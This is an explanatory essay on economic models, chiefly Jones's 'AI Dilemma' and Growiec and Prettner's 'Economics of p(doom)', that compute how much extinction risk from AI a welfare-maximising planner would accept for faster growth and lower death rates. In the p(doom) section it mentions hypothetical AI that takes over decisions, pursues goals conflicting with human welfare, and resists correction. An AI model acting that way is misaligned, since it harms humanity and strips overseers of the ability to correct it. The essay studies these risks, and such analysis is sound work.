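# Why lower death rates, not higher consumption, justify extinction risk in economic models of AI

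## The question and the quantities used to answer it

Advanced AI could speed up economic growth, but some of the people building it warn that it could also wipe out humanity. A few economists have asked how large a chance of extinction the benefits would justify. The best-known answer comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In his model, an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies at most a 4.9% chance of human extinction. If the AI also halves the death rate, the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes, that limit rises to 29%. Both figures assume γ = 2, which means that extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer.

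The 4.9% is surprisingly low. The American economy has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. At 10% a year, incomes would rise more than fiftyfold in forty years. Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. Even that justifies a risk of only 7.1% if the death rate doesn't fall.

Jones lectured on the model in May 2023 at Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, and wrote a conference draft that September. He set it out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, in November. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024. The percentages above come from the working paper.

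Jones uses simple models to see which forces matter. His stated goal is "not to provide an exact answer", because the answer depends on quantities nobody can measure precisely. He also cautions in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), that his results are neither predictions nor policy advice. The 10% growth rate is an assumption he chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the large gains to come late, because growth cannot speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of the tasks that still hold it back.

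### The planner's choice

In Jones's model, the decision is made by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by maximising expected welfare. Welfare is the sum of how good people's lives are in every year of the future. Expected welfare is the average welfare across possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For example, a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a future worth nothing have an expected welfare of 90, so the planner would prefer a certain future worth 91.

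Without AI, the future has welfare U₀. With AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise the future has welfare U_AI. Extinction counts as zero, so the planner uses AI as long as

(1 − δ) × U_AI > U₀.

The risk cutoff, δ*, is the value of δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U_AI.

If the actual risk is below δ*, using AI has higher expected welfare than never using it. Above δ*, the planner leaves AI alone.

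Each cutoff depends only on the ratio between the values of the two futures, so it implies how much better the good outcome is. A cutoff of 4.9% means that a future with 10% growth is only about 5% better, in total, than a future with 2% growth. A cutoff of 29% means that faster growth and a halved death rate together make the future about 41% better.

In Jones's deliberately simple model, the planner must either use AI now or never use it. Jones accepts that spending on safety might lower the risk and that delay might be best in the meantime, but his calculation applies once the risk can fall no further. His planner also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones points out that many people feel the second is worse, and a planner who agreed might set lower cutoffs.

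### Deaths, births and the weight of the future

To add up welfare over time, the planner has to know how many people will be alive and how much weight to give later years. Jones sets the death rate, m, at 1% a year in a world without AI. If the death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1/m, so a rate of 1% gives 100 years and a rate of 0.5% gives 200.

The model assumes a constant death rate to keep the algebra short, but real death rates climb steeply with age. At a constant 1% a year, 18% of a generation would be dead by age 20. Among American men, cumulative deaths do not reach that share until age 62 (Murphy and Topel, 2006, *The Value of Health and Longevity*). The constant rate also means that a 90-year-old in the model can expect to live as many more years as a child.

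Jones then adds up welfare with the formula

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) N_t u(c_t) dt,

where N_t is the number of people alive at time t, c_t is what each of them consumes, and u(c_t) is how good a year of life is at that consumption. The rate ρ stands for impatience: the planner gives less weight to welfare the later it comes. Births add to the population at a rate b and deaths shrink it at the rate m, so population grows at b − m. Put together, the weight on a future year's welfare per person shrinks at the rate

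ρ − b + m,

which is the effective discount rate. Jones assumes that ρ − b is 1%. With a death rate of 1%, the effective discount rate is 2%, so a given level of welfare per person counts for half as much when it lies 35 years ahead. A constant level that lasts forever adds up to 1/0.02, or 50, years' worth.

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, showed that for a single person the risk of death works just like extra impatience, because that person may not live to see the future. Jones's planner applies the same arithmetic to a whole population, so the discount rate includes the death rate.

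Including a birth rate in the model involves an ethical assumption, because the welfare of people who do not yet exist is added to the sum once they are alive. This is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, including the welfare of additional people. On its main rival, the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. The planner in the model takes the total view, so the notes from Markus' Academy describe a "total utilitarian".

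### What consumption adds to a year of life

That leaves u(c), the utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives each level of consumption a number for how good life is at that level. Jones uses the standard one in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is a person's yearly consumption and ū is a constant. The important parameter is γ, the curvature, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. That value equals c^(−γ). When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1, three quarters if γ is 2, and seven eighths if γ is 3. Jones explained to SIEPR that another thousand dollars matters a lot to someone poor and less to someone rich.

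Curvature also determines how much people dislike gambles. If extra money quickly loses its value to someone, winning a bet helps them much less than losing the same amount would hurt. Economists therefore also call γ relative risk aversion, and some papers write it as θ. Because γ is the same at every level of consumption, the function is called constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA.

A small example shows how much turns on γ. Take average American consumption today as 1, and leave out ū for the moment.

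| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1: log c | γ = 2: −1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 4.61 | −0.01 |
| Rising without limit | Rises without limit | Approaches 0 |

With γ = 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility however rich people already are, so utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and an endless series of doublings adds 1 in total. Utility with a ceiling like this is called bounded, and the standard function is bounded whenever γ is above 1.

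Consumption may be too narrow a measure of how good life is. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) infer from what Americans pay for safety that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the standard utility function implies that it roughly doubled. Their estimate varies widely with the interest rate.

### Why death is zero and life needs a constant

Every number in the γ = 2 column is negative or, at the limit, zero. The sign matters because the planner compares being alive with being dead, which requires a number for death on the same scale. The sign would not matter if the planner compared only levels of consumption, because adding the same constant to every number does not change their ranking.

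Economists solved this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, in work on the value of safety and medicine. Rosen starts with a person who survives with probability p and then enjoys utility a(c), and who otherwise dies and gets some constant, M. Expected utility is

p × a(c) + (1 − p) × M.

Subtracting M from both outcomes sets the utility of death to zero and makes expected utility p × u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M. The person still ranks every gamble the same way. Only the gap between life and death affects the choice, so we don't need to know how good or bad death is in itself. Murphy and Topel use the same normalisation to value better health. They find that gains in life expectancy after 1900, about 30 years at birth, were worth over $1.2 million to the representative American in 2000. Jones adopts this framework, which he also used in a 2007 paper with Robert Hall.

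If death has a utility of zero, life must have a utility above zero, or the planner would have no reason to avoid extinction. The constant ū raises it above zero. When γ is above 1, ū is also the maximum utility of a year of life, approached as consumption goes to infinity.

### How a $10 million life becomes v = 6

The size of ū has to come from evidence about how much people want to stay alive, so economists look at what people give up for small cuts in their risk of dying. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This sum is the value of a statistical life, which is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

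Jones also uses $10 million, for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. Dividing one by the other gives $250,000 for a year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Jones calls this ratio v(c), the value of a life-year, and defines it as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The numerator is the utility of a year alive. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts that utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. The ratio exceeds 1 because the last dollar a person spends does far less good than the first dollars, which buy food and shelter worth much more than their price.

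Jones's v of 6 is probably somewhat low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with later updates) lists $13.2 million for 2023, the year of the working paper, and $14.2 million for 2025. The 2023 figure would give a v of about 8 at the same consumption. Dividing by 40 also values a year of life four decades away as much as this year, whereas Murphy and Topel discount future life-years at the rate of interest. At 3%, the 40 years are equivalent to 23, so a $10 million value of life implies a v of nearly 11. A higher v makes extinction a larger loss relative to any gain in consumption, so Jones's choice of 6 makes the risk look more worth taking.

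The value of v determines ū. At today's consumption, c = 1, the formula for v reduces to ū + 1/(1−γ), or to ū alone for log utility (γ = 1). Setting v equal to 6 gives ū = 6 when γ is 1, ū = 7 when γ is 2, and ū = 6.5 when γ is 3.

With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, and below that the function implies that life is worse than death. (With log utility, this happens below about $100.) Many people live on less than $5,700, and it is hard to believe that their lives are worse than death, which is a reason to distrust the function at incomes far below those Jones fitted it to. For the average American with γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 today, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

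## Why extra consumption justifies little extinction risk

The ceiling on utility already limits how much extinction risk higher consumption can justify. Suppose γ is 2 and everyone would stay at today's utility of 6 without AI, but AI could raise them to the maximum of 7 at once and forever. The risk cutoff would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With γ = 3, the maximum is 6.5 and the cutoff falls to about 8%. Log utility has no maximum, so a large enough rise in consumption can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

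These figures assume unlimited consumption. To find how much risk a planner would take for a finite gain, Jones begins with a simpler model than the one used to calculate the 4.9% and the 29%. In this model, AI doesn't affect ordinary death rates, and the planner decides only how long to run the AI.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Each year of AI raises consumption at a rate g and brings a chance δ of extinction. (Here δ is a yearly risk, whereas in the formula for the cutoff it was a one-time risk.) After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to

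c = c₀ e^(gT),

and the chance that humanity has survived is

S = e^(−δT).

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, ten years of AI multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival.

To keep the problem short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at the start. The planner picks T, humanity either dies out or doesn't, and the survivors consume c every year from then on. So T measures how heavily the planner uses AI, and the years are only a convenient unit. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

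e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀ e^(gT)).

A longer run makes survival less likely but life better for the survivors. Running AI slightly longer adds g × c to each person's consumption, per year of extra running time, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c). The gain is therefore g × c × u′(c). The loss is δ × u(c), the added chance of extinction times the utility of being alive. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

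δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) turns the left side into v(c), the value of a life-year in years of consumption:

v(c*) = g/δ.

Here c* is the level of consumption at which the planner should stop running AI, and the right side is the growth AI produces per unit of extinction risk. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the ratio is 10, so the planner runs AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

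When v is 6, a 1% chance of extinction is about as bad as a permanent 6% cut in everyone's consumption. An AI that carries this risk but adds 10% to consumption is worth running. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent cut is 12%, and a 10% gain no longer makes up for it.

Neither population nor the discount rate affects the planner's decision here. As the notes from Markus' Academy (2023) point out, the planner only compares the value of the lives at stake with the gain from growth. A larger population means more lives to lose but also more people to enrich, and a planner who cares about the distant future gives more weight to both the lost years and the richer years. These effects cancel only if everything happens at once, so they don't cancel in models where growth takes time.

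### Why the value of life rises with consumption

The planner eventually stops because v rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on γ. With today's average American consumption as 1 and v set to 6 at that level, the formulas are:

- γ = 1: v = 6 + log c
- γ = 2: v = 7c − 1
- γ = 3: v = 6.5c² − 0.5

When someone's consumption doubles, a further 1% rise is worth twice as many dollars. With log utility, each dollar does half as much good, so the 1% rise does exactly as much good as before. The value of a life-year goes up only because life itself has become somewhat better, which raises v from 6 to 6.7.

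With γ = 2, each dollar is worth a quarter of what it was, so a 1% rise does half as much good. Life is still slightly better than before, so v more than doubles, to 13. With γ = 3, the 1% rise does a quarter as much good, and v rises to 25.5. In each case a richer person has at least as much to lose from dying, but if γ is above 1, further growth benefits them less and less.

Jones sets g at 10% and tries two yearly risks, 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up". In models where growth comes from researchers' ideas, 10% growth requires the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

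| Yearly risk, δ | Curvature, γ | Best length of run | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total extinction risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 years | 54.6 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, v has to rise from 6 to 10. Under log utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a rise of 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and by then the chance of survival has fallen to 67%. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Jones told SIEPR he was surprised that people with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

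With γ = 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. The planner therefore stops after four and a half years, having taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

The last column gives the risk on the planner's best run, which is lower than the largest risk the planner would accept for the same gain. If a planner with log utility had to choose between a 55-fold rise in consumption and no rise at all, it would accept an extinction risk of up to 40% for the rise, because utility would go from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, the planner would accept a risk of up to 5.7% for the 57% rise in consumption.

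Under log utility, running AI for the best length of time gives the planner a 67% chance of a utility of 10. That is an expected utility of 6.7, compared with 6 for leaving AI alone, so expected welfare rises by 12%. With γ = 2, it rises by 1.4%. A planner with γ = 2 would therefore lose very little by refusing AI altogether, if AI offers only consumption.

### Why the log case swings so widely

A planner with log utility uses AI for 40 years if the yearly extinction risk is 1%, but not at all if it is 2%. The choice is this sensitive because, under log utility, v rises very little as consumption grows, so raising g/δ by 1 multiplies consumption at the stopping point by 2.7. With γ = 2, the same increase adds only a seventh of today's average consumption.

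The decision to start is the same for everyone on average consumption, whatever their γ, because they all begin with a v of 6. If g is 10%, the planner leaves AI off whenever the yearly risk is above 1.67%. Below that point the paths separate quickly. Applying the stopping rule to other yearly risks gives these totals:

| Yearly risk, δ | Total risk taken, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
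| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

In the log column, a lower yearly risk from AI makes the planner more likely to end up destroying humanity, because the planner responds to every improvement in safety by running AI for longer. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the best run lasts 940 years. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk of extinction approaches 63%.

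With γ = 2, by contrast, the total risk never exceeds 5.4% for any growth rate and yearly risk, and with γ = 3 it never exceeds 2.9%. Jones invented his values of δ, and the precise length of the run depends on them. But as long as utility has a ceiling and v starts at 6, extra consumption justifies a risk of only a few percent, whatever the value of δ.

The log result also depends on the value of life, v. If v is 8 today, roughly what the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life implies, the optimal time to run AI at a yearly risk of 1% falls from 40 years to 20, and the total risk falls from 33% to 18%. If v is 11, as it would be if we discounted future life-years at 3%, the planner never switches AI on. Accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction therefore requires both a low γ and a fairly low value of life.

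### Who would accept more risk

Since v rises with consumption, rich and poor people would make different choices about the same AI. For each person, AI is worth switching on if the yearly extinction risk is at most g/v(c). With g at 10%, the limits are as follows.

| Yearly consumption | Highest acceptable yearly risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
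| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| $160,000 | 1.4% | 0.4% |

Under log utility (γ = 1), income makes little difference to the extinction risk a person would accept. With γ = 2, a person consuming $20,000 would accept ten times the yearly risk that a person consuming $160,000 would. At a yearly risk of 2%, which is too high for the average American, AI would still be worth using for people who consume less than about $15,000 (γ = 1) or $34,000 (γ = 2). Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries, and poorer people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

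There are two problems with taking this as a guide to what poor people want. The first is that the calculation assumes they get the full 10% growth. If most of the gains went to people who were already rich, the poor would face the same risk for a much smaller gain.

The standard function also fits low incomes badly, so it probably overstates how much risk the poor would take. With γ = 2, it puts the value of a year of life below a year's consumption (v < 1) for anyone who consumes less than about $11,000 a year. Jones cites Rosen's objection that a year of life is surely worth at least what a person consumes in it, since they must be alive to consume anything.

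People also differ in γ, and it may be lower among the wealthy. Jones suggested to SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate far more risk than the average person. A founder with log utility who consumes $40 million a year has a v of about 13, as does someone with γ = 2 who consumes $80,000. Both would accept the same maximum yearly risk, although the founder consumes 500 times as much. Because extinction would kill everyone, whoever makes the decision imposes their own γ on everyone else.

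### Growth that would happen anyway

The simple model exaggerates the case for AI by assuming that incomes would not grow without it. If incomes would grow at 2% a year without AI, an AI that raises growth to 10% adds only eight percentage points. Extinction is also a greater loss, because it destroys a future in which people would have become richer even without AI.

To see how much this matters, let growth and risk unfold over time, with growth falling back to g₀ = 2% when the planner switches AI off. Under log utility, the stopping rule becomes

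v(c*) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ.

The new term on the left, g₀/ρ, is the value of the ordinary growth still to come. On the right, only the growth that AI adds counts as a benefit. With a yearly risk of 1% and a discount rate of 2% (the effective rate in Jones's richer model), the left side is 6 + log c + 1 and the right side is 8, so the planner stops when log c reaches 1. That takes ten years instead of 40, and the total risk falls from 33% to just under 10%. With a discount rate of 4%, the planner stops after 15 years.

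With γ = 2 or 3, the planner no longer switches AI on at either discount rate. Ordinary growth would bring people much of the way to the ceiling, so AI mostly gets them there sooner. For γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%, even a short run would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk were below 0.6%. Ordinary growth also reduces the largest possible gain, halving the cutoff for unlimited consumption from 14% to 7.1% in Jones's richer model.

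Growth also affects whether the planner should wait for AI to become safer. After 35 years of 2% growth, consumption has doubled, and with γ = 2 the highest acceptable yearly risk has fallen from 0.6% to 0.3%. Waiting therefore makes AI more attractive only if safety research reduces the risk faster than rising incomes reduce the risk people will accept, which here is about 2% a year.

### A model that measures utility from subsistence

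All these results use the same utility function and the same value of life, so a model by other economists is a useful check. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how large a chance of extinction from transformative AI a planner would accept. They define transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that growth can explode only if AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise limit growth.

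They break the chance of catastrophe into four parts: p₁, that transformative AI arrives; p₂, that it takes over if it arrives; p₃, that its goals then conflict with human welfare; and p₄, that an AI with good goals at first later goes wrong and resists correction. The total is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Growiec and Prettner calculate how high a p(doom) the planner would tolerate, and don't try to predict the real figure. They use growth of 1.75% without AI and between 5% and 40% with it, discount rates from 0.2% to 5%, and a curvature θ of 0.7, 1, 1.5 or 2.

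In the paper's main example, AI raises growth to 30%, the discount rate is 3% and θ is 1.5. If misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28%.) The limit is 45% with log utility (θ = 1) and about 0.001% with θ = 2. With θ = 0.7, utility grows so quickly that the future with AI has infinite value, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

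Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner find that tolerance for extinction risk is high when utility is unbounded and low when it is bounded. But for the same growth and curvature, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%, while theirs is less than 0.001% at a discount rate of 3%.

Nearly all of this gap comes from how they set the value of being alive. Jones adds a constant to utility and chooses it to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner use

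u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive. Utility is then zero at subsistence, the same as for death, and the value of a life-year follows from how far above subsistence people are.

The reported risks fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year. When θ is 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $17 million, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000.

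The next table repeats their calculation for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, first with their utility function and then with v set to 6.

| Curvature, θ | Value of a life-year in Growiec and Prettner | Risk tolerated in Growiec and Prettner | Risk tolerated if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | Any short of certainty | Any short of certainty |
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
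| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Matching utility to the value of life raises the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 16% in Growiec and Prettner's main example. Even within their own approach, a more realistic subsistence level of $1,000 a year would raise it to about 10%. The choice matters because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whom they quote, have mentioned chances of catastrophe of roughly 10% to 25%. All of these risks exceed a limit of 0.28%, but those at the lower end would be acceptable under a limit of 16%.

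Their model therefore supports the claim that curvature matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence that the acceptable risk is close to zero. The result of "a few percent" holds for γ = 2 with 10% growth, but the 16% figure shows that it doesn't hold for every γ above 1. With a γ of 1.5, people are further below the ceiling, and 30% growth moves them towards it much faster.

Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later. In their main example, the planner would accept AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only if it does so at least 196 years after taking over. Under log utility, 42 years would be enough. The 196-year figure is equivalent to the 0.28%, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after year 196 makes up 0.28% of the value of the future. With v set to 6, the minimum delay falls to about 63 years.

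If the risk of extinction instead keeps rising as people get richer, extinction will eventually happen, and faster growth brings it closer. The planner with θ = 1.5 or 2 therefore refuses AI unless wealth has almost no effect on the risk.

The effect of patience on acceptable risk depends on the utility function. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because it would care more about the rich future that AI might bring. This holds in their results for log utility, where the acceptable risk is 88% at a discount rate of 0.2% and 34% at a rate of 5%. When θ is 1.5, however, the patient planner accepts a risk of only 0.08%, compared with 0.28% for the impatient one. Utility then has a ceiling, and ordinary growth eventually brings people close to it, so a patient planner has little reason to risk extinction to get there sooner.

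### What the planner would pay for safety

A planner who can't stop AI might still be able to pay to make it safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest share of consumption that the planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. They report detailed figures only for log utility, since with a higher θ the planner would give up almost all consumption. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

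People could give up 87.5% of their consumption forever because consumption is growing by 30% a year. At that rate it rises eightfold in seven years, so the sacrifice is equivalent to delaying the whole path of growth by seven years. The first years would be very hard, with consumption far below today's, but after that people would be richer than they are now and getting richer quickly.

The figure also depends much less on the value of life than the tolerated risks do. With v set to 6, the planner would still give up 80% of consumption. The planner in the same example would give up a quarter of consumption to avoid much smaller risks, a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner compare this with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and conclude that it spends far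 too little.

Their figures are the most that complete safety could be worth, but the right budget would be far smaller if the first few billion dollars removed most of the risk, or if no amount of money removed much of it. Jones accounts for the effectiveness of spending in his 2025 paper *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the money reduces the risk. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the planner ignores future generations.

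None of the tolerated risks or payments in Growiec and Prettner includes a gain in longevity. They briefly discuss a fall in the background risk of extinction from causes such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, which they treat as equivalent to the lower mortality in Jones's model. They write that such a fall would favour AI, but that the background risk is so small compared with the danger from AI that removing it would change little. This is a reasonable argument about extinction risks such as asteroids, but it doesn't apply to ordinary deaths. In Jones's model, 1% of the population dies every year even if humanity survives.

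## Why lower death rates justify much more risk

Jones's second model lets AI reduce these ordinary deaths. Jones reasons that an AI that can raise growth to 10% a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. The planner faces the one-time gamble used to define the risk cutoff. If the planner adopts AI and humanity survives, consumption growth and the death rate both move to new constant levels. If the planner refuses, growth stays at 2% and the death rate at 1%.

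The cutoff in the second model, δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI, depends only on how valuable the two futures are, not on invented yearly risks like those in the first model. Anyone can compare it with their own estimate of the danger. But Jones's assumptions favor AI, because the faster growth and the lower death rate both begin on the first day.

### The value of each future

With constant growth, the sum of future welfare has a short formula. Utility in year t has a fixed part, ū, and a part that changes as consumption grows. The weight on each year shrinks at the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m. A constant amount whose weight shrinks at a rate k adds up to 1/k times that amount, so for γ above 1

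U(g, m) = N₀ × [ ū/(ρ − b + m) + (c₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ)) / (ρ − b + m + (γ−1)g) ].

Today's population, N₀, is the same in both futures and cancels out of the cutoff, so we can count welfare per person alive today. With γ = 2, ρ − b = 1% and today's consumption as 1, the formula becomes

U(g, m) = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g).

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone had the maximum utility of 7 from today on. The second term subtracts the utility people miss because their consumption is finite. Someone who consumes c falls short of the maximum by 1/c. This shortfall is 1 today and shrinks at rate g as people get richer.

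Without AI, the first term is 7/0.02 = 350 and the second is 1/0.04 = 25, so the future is worth 325. The other futures have the following values.

| Future (γ = 2) | Value at the ceiling | Shortfall | Welfare | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 350 | 25 | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 350 | 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 350 | 0 | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 466.7 | 8.7 | 458.0 | 29.0% |
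| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 466.7 | 0 | 466.7 | 30.4% |

For 10% growth, for example, the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Higher consumption can only reduce the shortfall, which starts at 25 out of 350. A lower death rate raises the value at the ceiling because more people are alive in each future year.

One unit of welfare here is worth a year of today's average consumption, or about $40,000. Raising growth to 10% is then worth about $670,000 per person alive today, and halving the death rate as well is worth another $4.7 million. Both figures include the welfare of people born later.

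### Jones's results

Jones calculates the cutoff for three values of γ. The lowest, 1.01, stands in for log utility.

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption hardly changes the cutoff, but halving the death rate multiplies it by 6 or 14. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* describes the effect of doubling lifespans as roughly an order of magnitude. Jones told SIEPR that the size of this increase surprised him.

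Some of Jones's later summaries round the figures loosely. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, his slide deck from October 2025, puts the cutoff without longevity gains at "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The cutoff is 1.9% for γ = 3 but 4.9% for γ = 2.

### What a singularity adds

With γ = 2, infinite consumption and 10% growth lead to the same utility ceiling of 7 and differ only in how soon people get there. Average utility is 6 today. At 10% growth it reaches 6.5 after seven years and 6.9 after 23 years, compared with 35 and 115 years at the ordinary 2%. A singularity raises it to 7 immediately, but the advantage over 10% growth is less than one unit and comes mainly in the first two decades.

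Measured over the whole future, 10% growth removes two thirds of the shortfall of 25. A singularity removes the remaining third as well.

When AI doesn't affect the death rate, Jones's formula for the singularity cutoff splits into two factors:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/(ρ − b + m)).

The first factor is the share of the maximum utility that people lack today. With v at 6, this is a seventh if γ is 2 and a thirteenth if γ is 3. The second factor allows for ordinary growth, g₀, which would gradually close the gap without AI. It halves the gain if γ is 2 and cuts it to a third if γ is 3. The product of the two factors is 1/14, or 7.1%, if γ is 2 and 1/39, or 2.6%, if γ is 3.

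Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity", because everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates. This is roughly right when γ is 2 or 3, but far off when γ is near 1, which is close to log utility. When γ is 1.01, utility is 6 today and approaches a ceiling of 106 very slowly. After a century of 10% growth, people would consume 22,000 times as much as now, but their utility would be only about 15.5. Over the whole future, 10% growth adds only 4% as much utility as a singularity would, which is why the cutoff is 35% for 10% growth and 93.4% for a singularity.

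When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility. The planner then accepts any extinction risk short of certainty. Even if humanity had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, a millionth of an infinite value is still infinite and exceeds the finite value of a world without AI.

Jones calls this result "unappealing" and notes that a large literature in economics uses a γ above 1 instead. The result is a good reason not to combine unbounded utility with infinite consumption, but it is little evidence of how quickly extra consumption loses its value for actual people, since nobody has faced such a choice.

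If γ is well below 1, the planner would take almost any risk even for finite growth. At Jones's discount rate of 2%, growth of 10% makes the future infinitely valuable once γ is 0.8 or lower, because utility then grows at least as fast as discounting shrinks its weight.

The results for γ above 1 depend on a fixed upper limit on utility, ū. Houlden (2024) passes on an objection from the economist Philip Trammell in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post explaining Jones's paper to effective altruists (EAs). Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicines or electronics, so the best life money could buy has improved. New products may therefore raise ū.

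A fairly small rise in the ceiling would change the result. Suppose γ is 2 and AI led to products that lifted the ceiling from 7 to 8.7, while ordinary progress left it at 7. Infinite consumption would then justify a 25% risk of extinction even if the death rate did not fall. If ordinary research would eventually have invented the same products, AI's only contribution would be to bring them sooner, and the cutoff would be lower. So the case against risking extinction for consumption is strongest if AI mostly gives people more of what they can already buy.

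### Growth and longevity separately

In Jones's table, a lower death rate always comes together with faster growth or infinite consumption. To see what longevity contributes by itself, we can use the same formula with growth left at 2%. For γ = 2, a halved death rate gives

7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 466.7 − 28.6 = 438.1,

and a cutoff of 1 − 325/438.1, or 25.8%. The next table does the same calculation for the other two values of γ.

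| Curvature, γ | 10% growth alone | Halved death rate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

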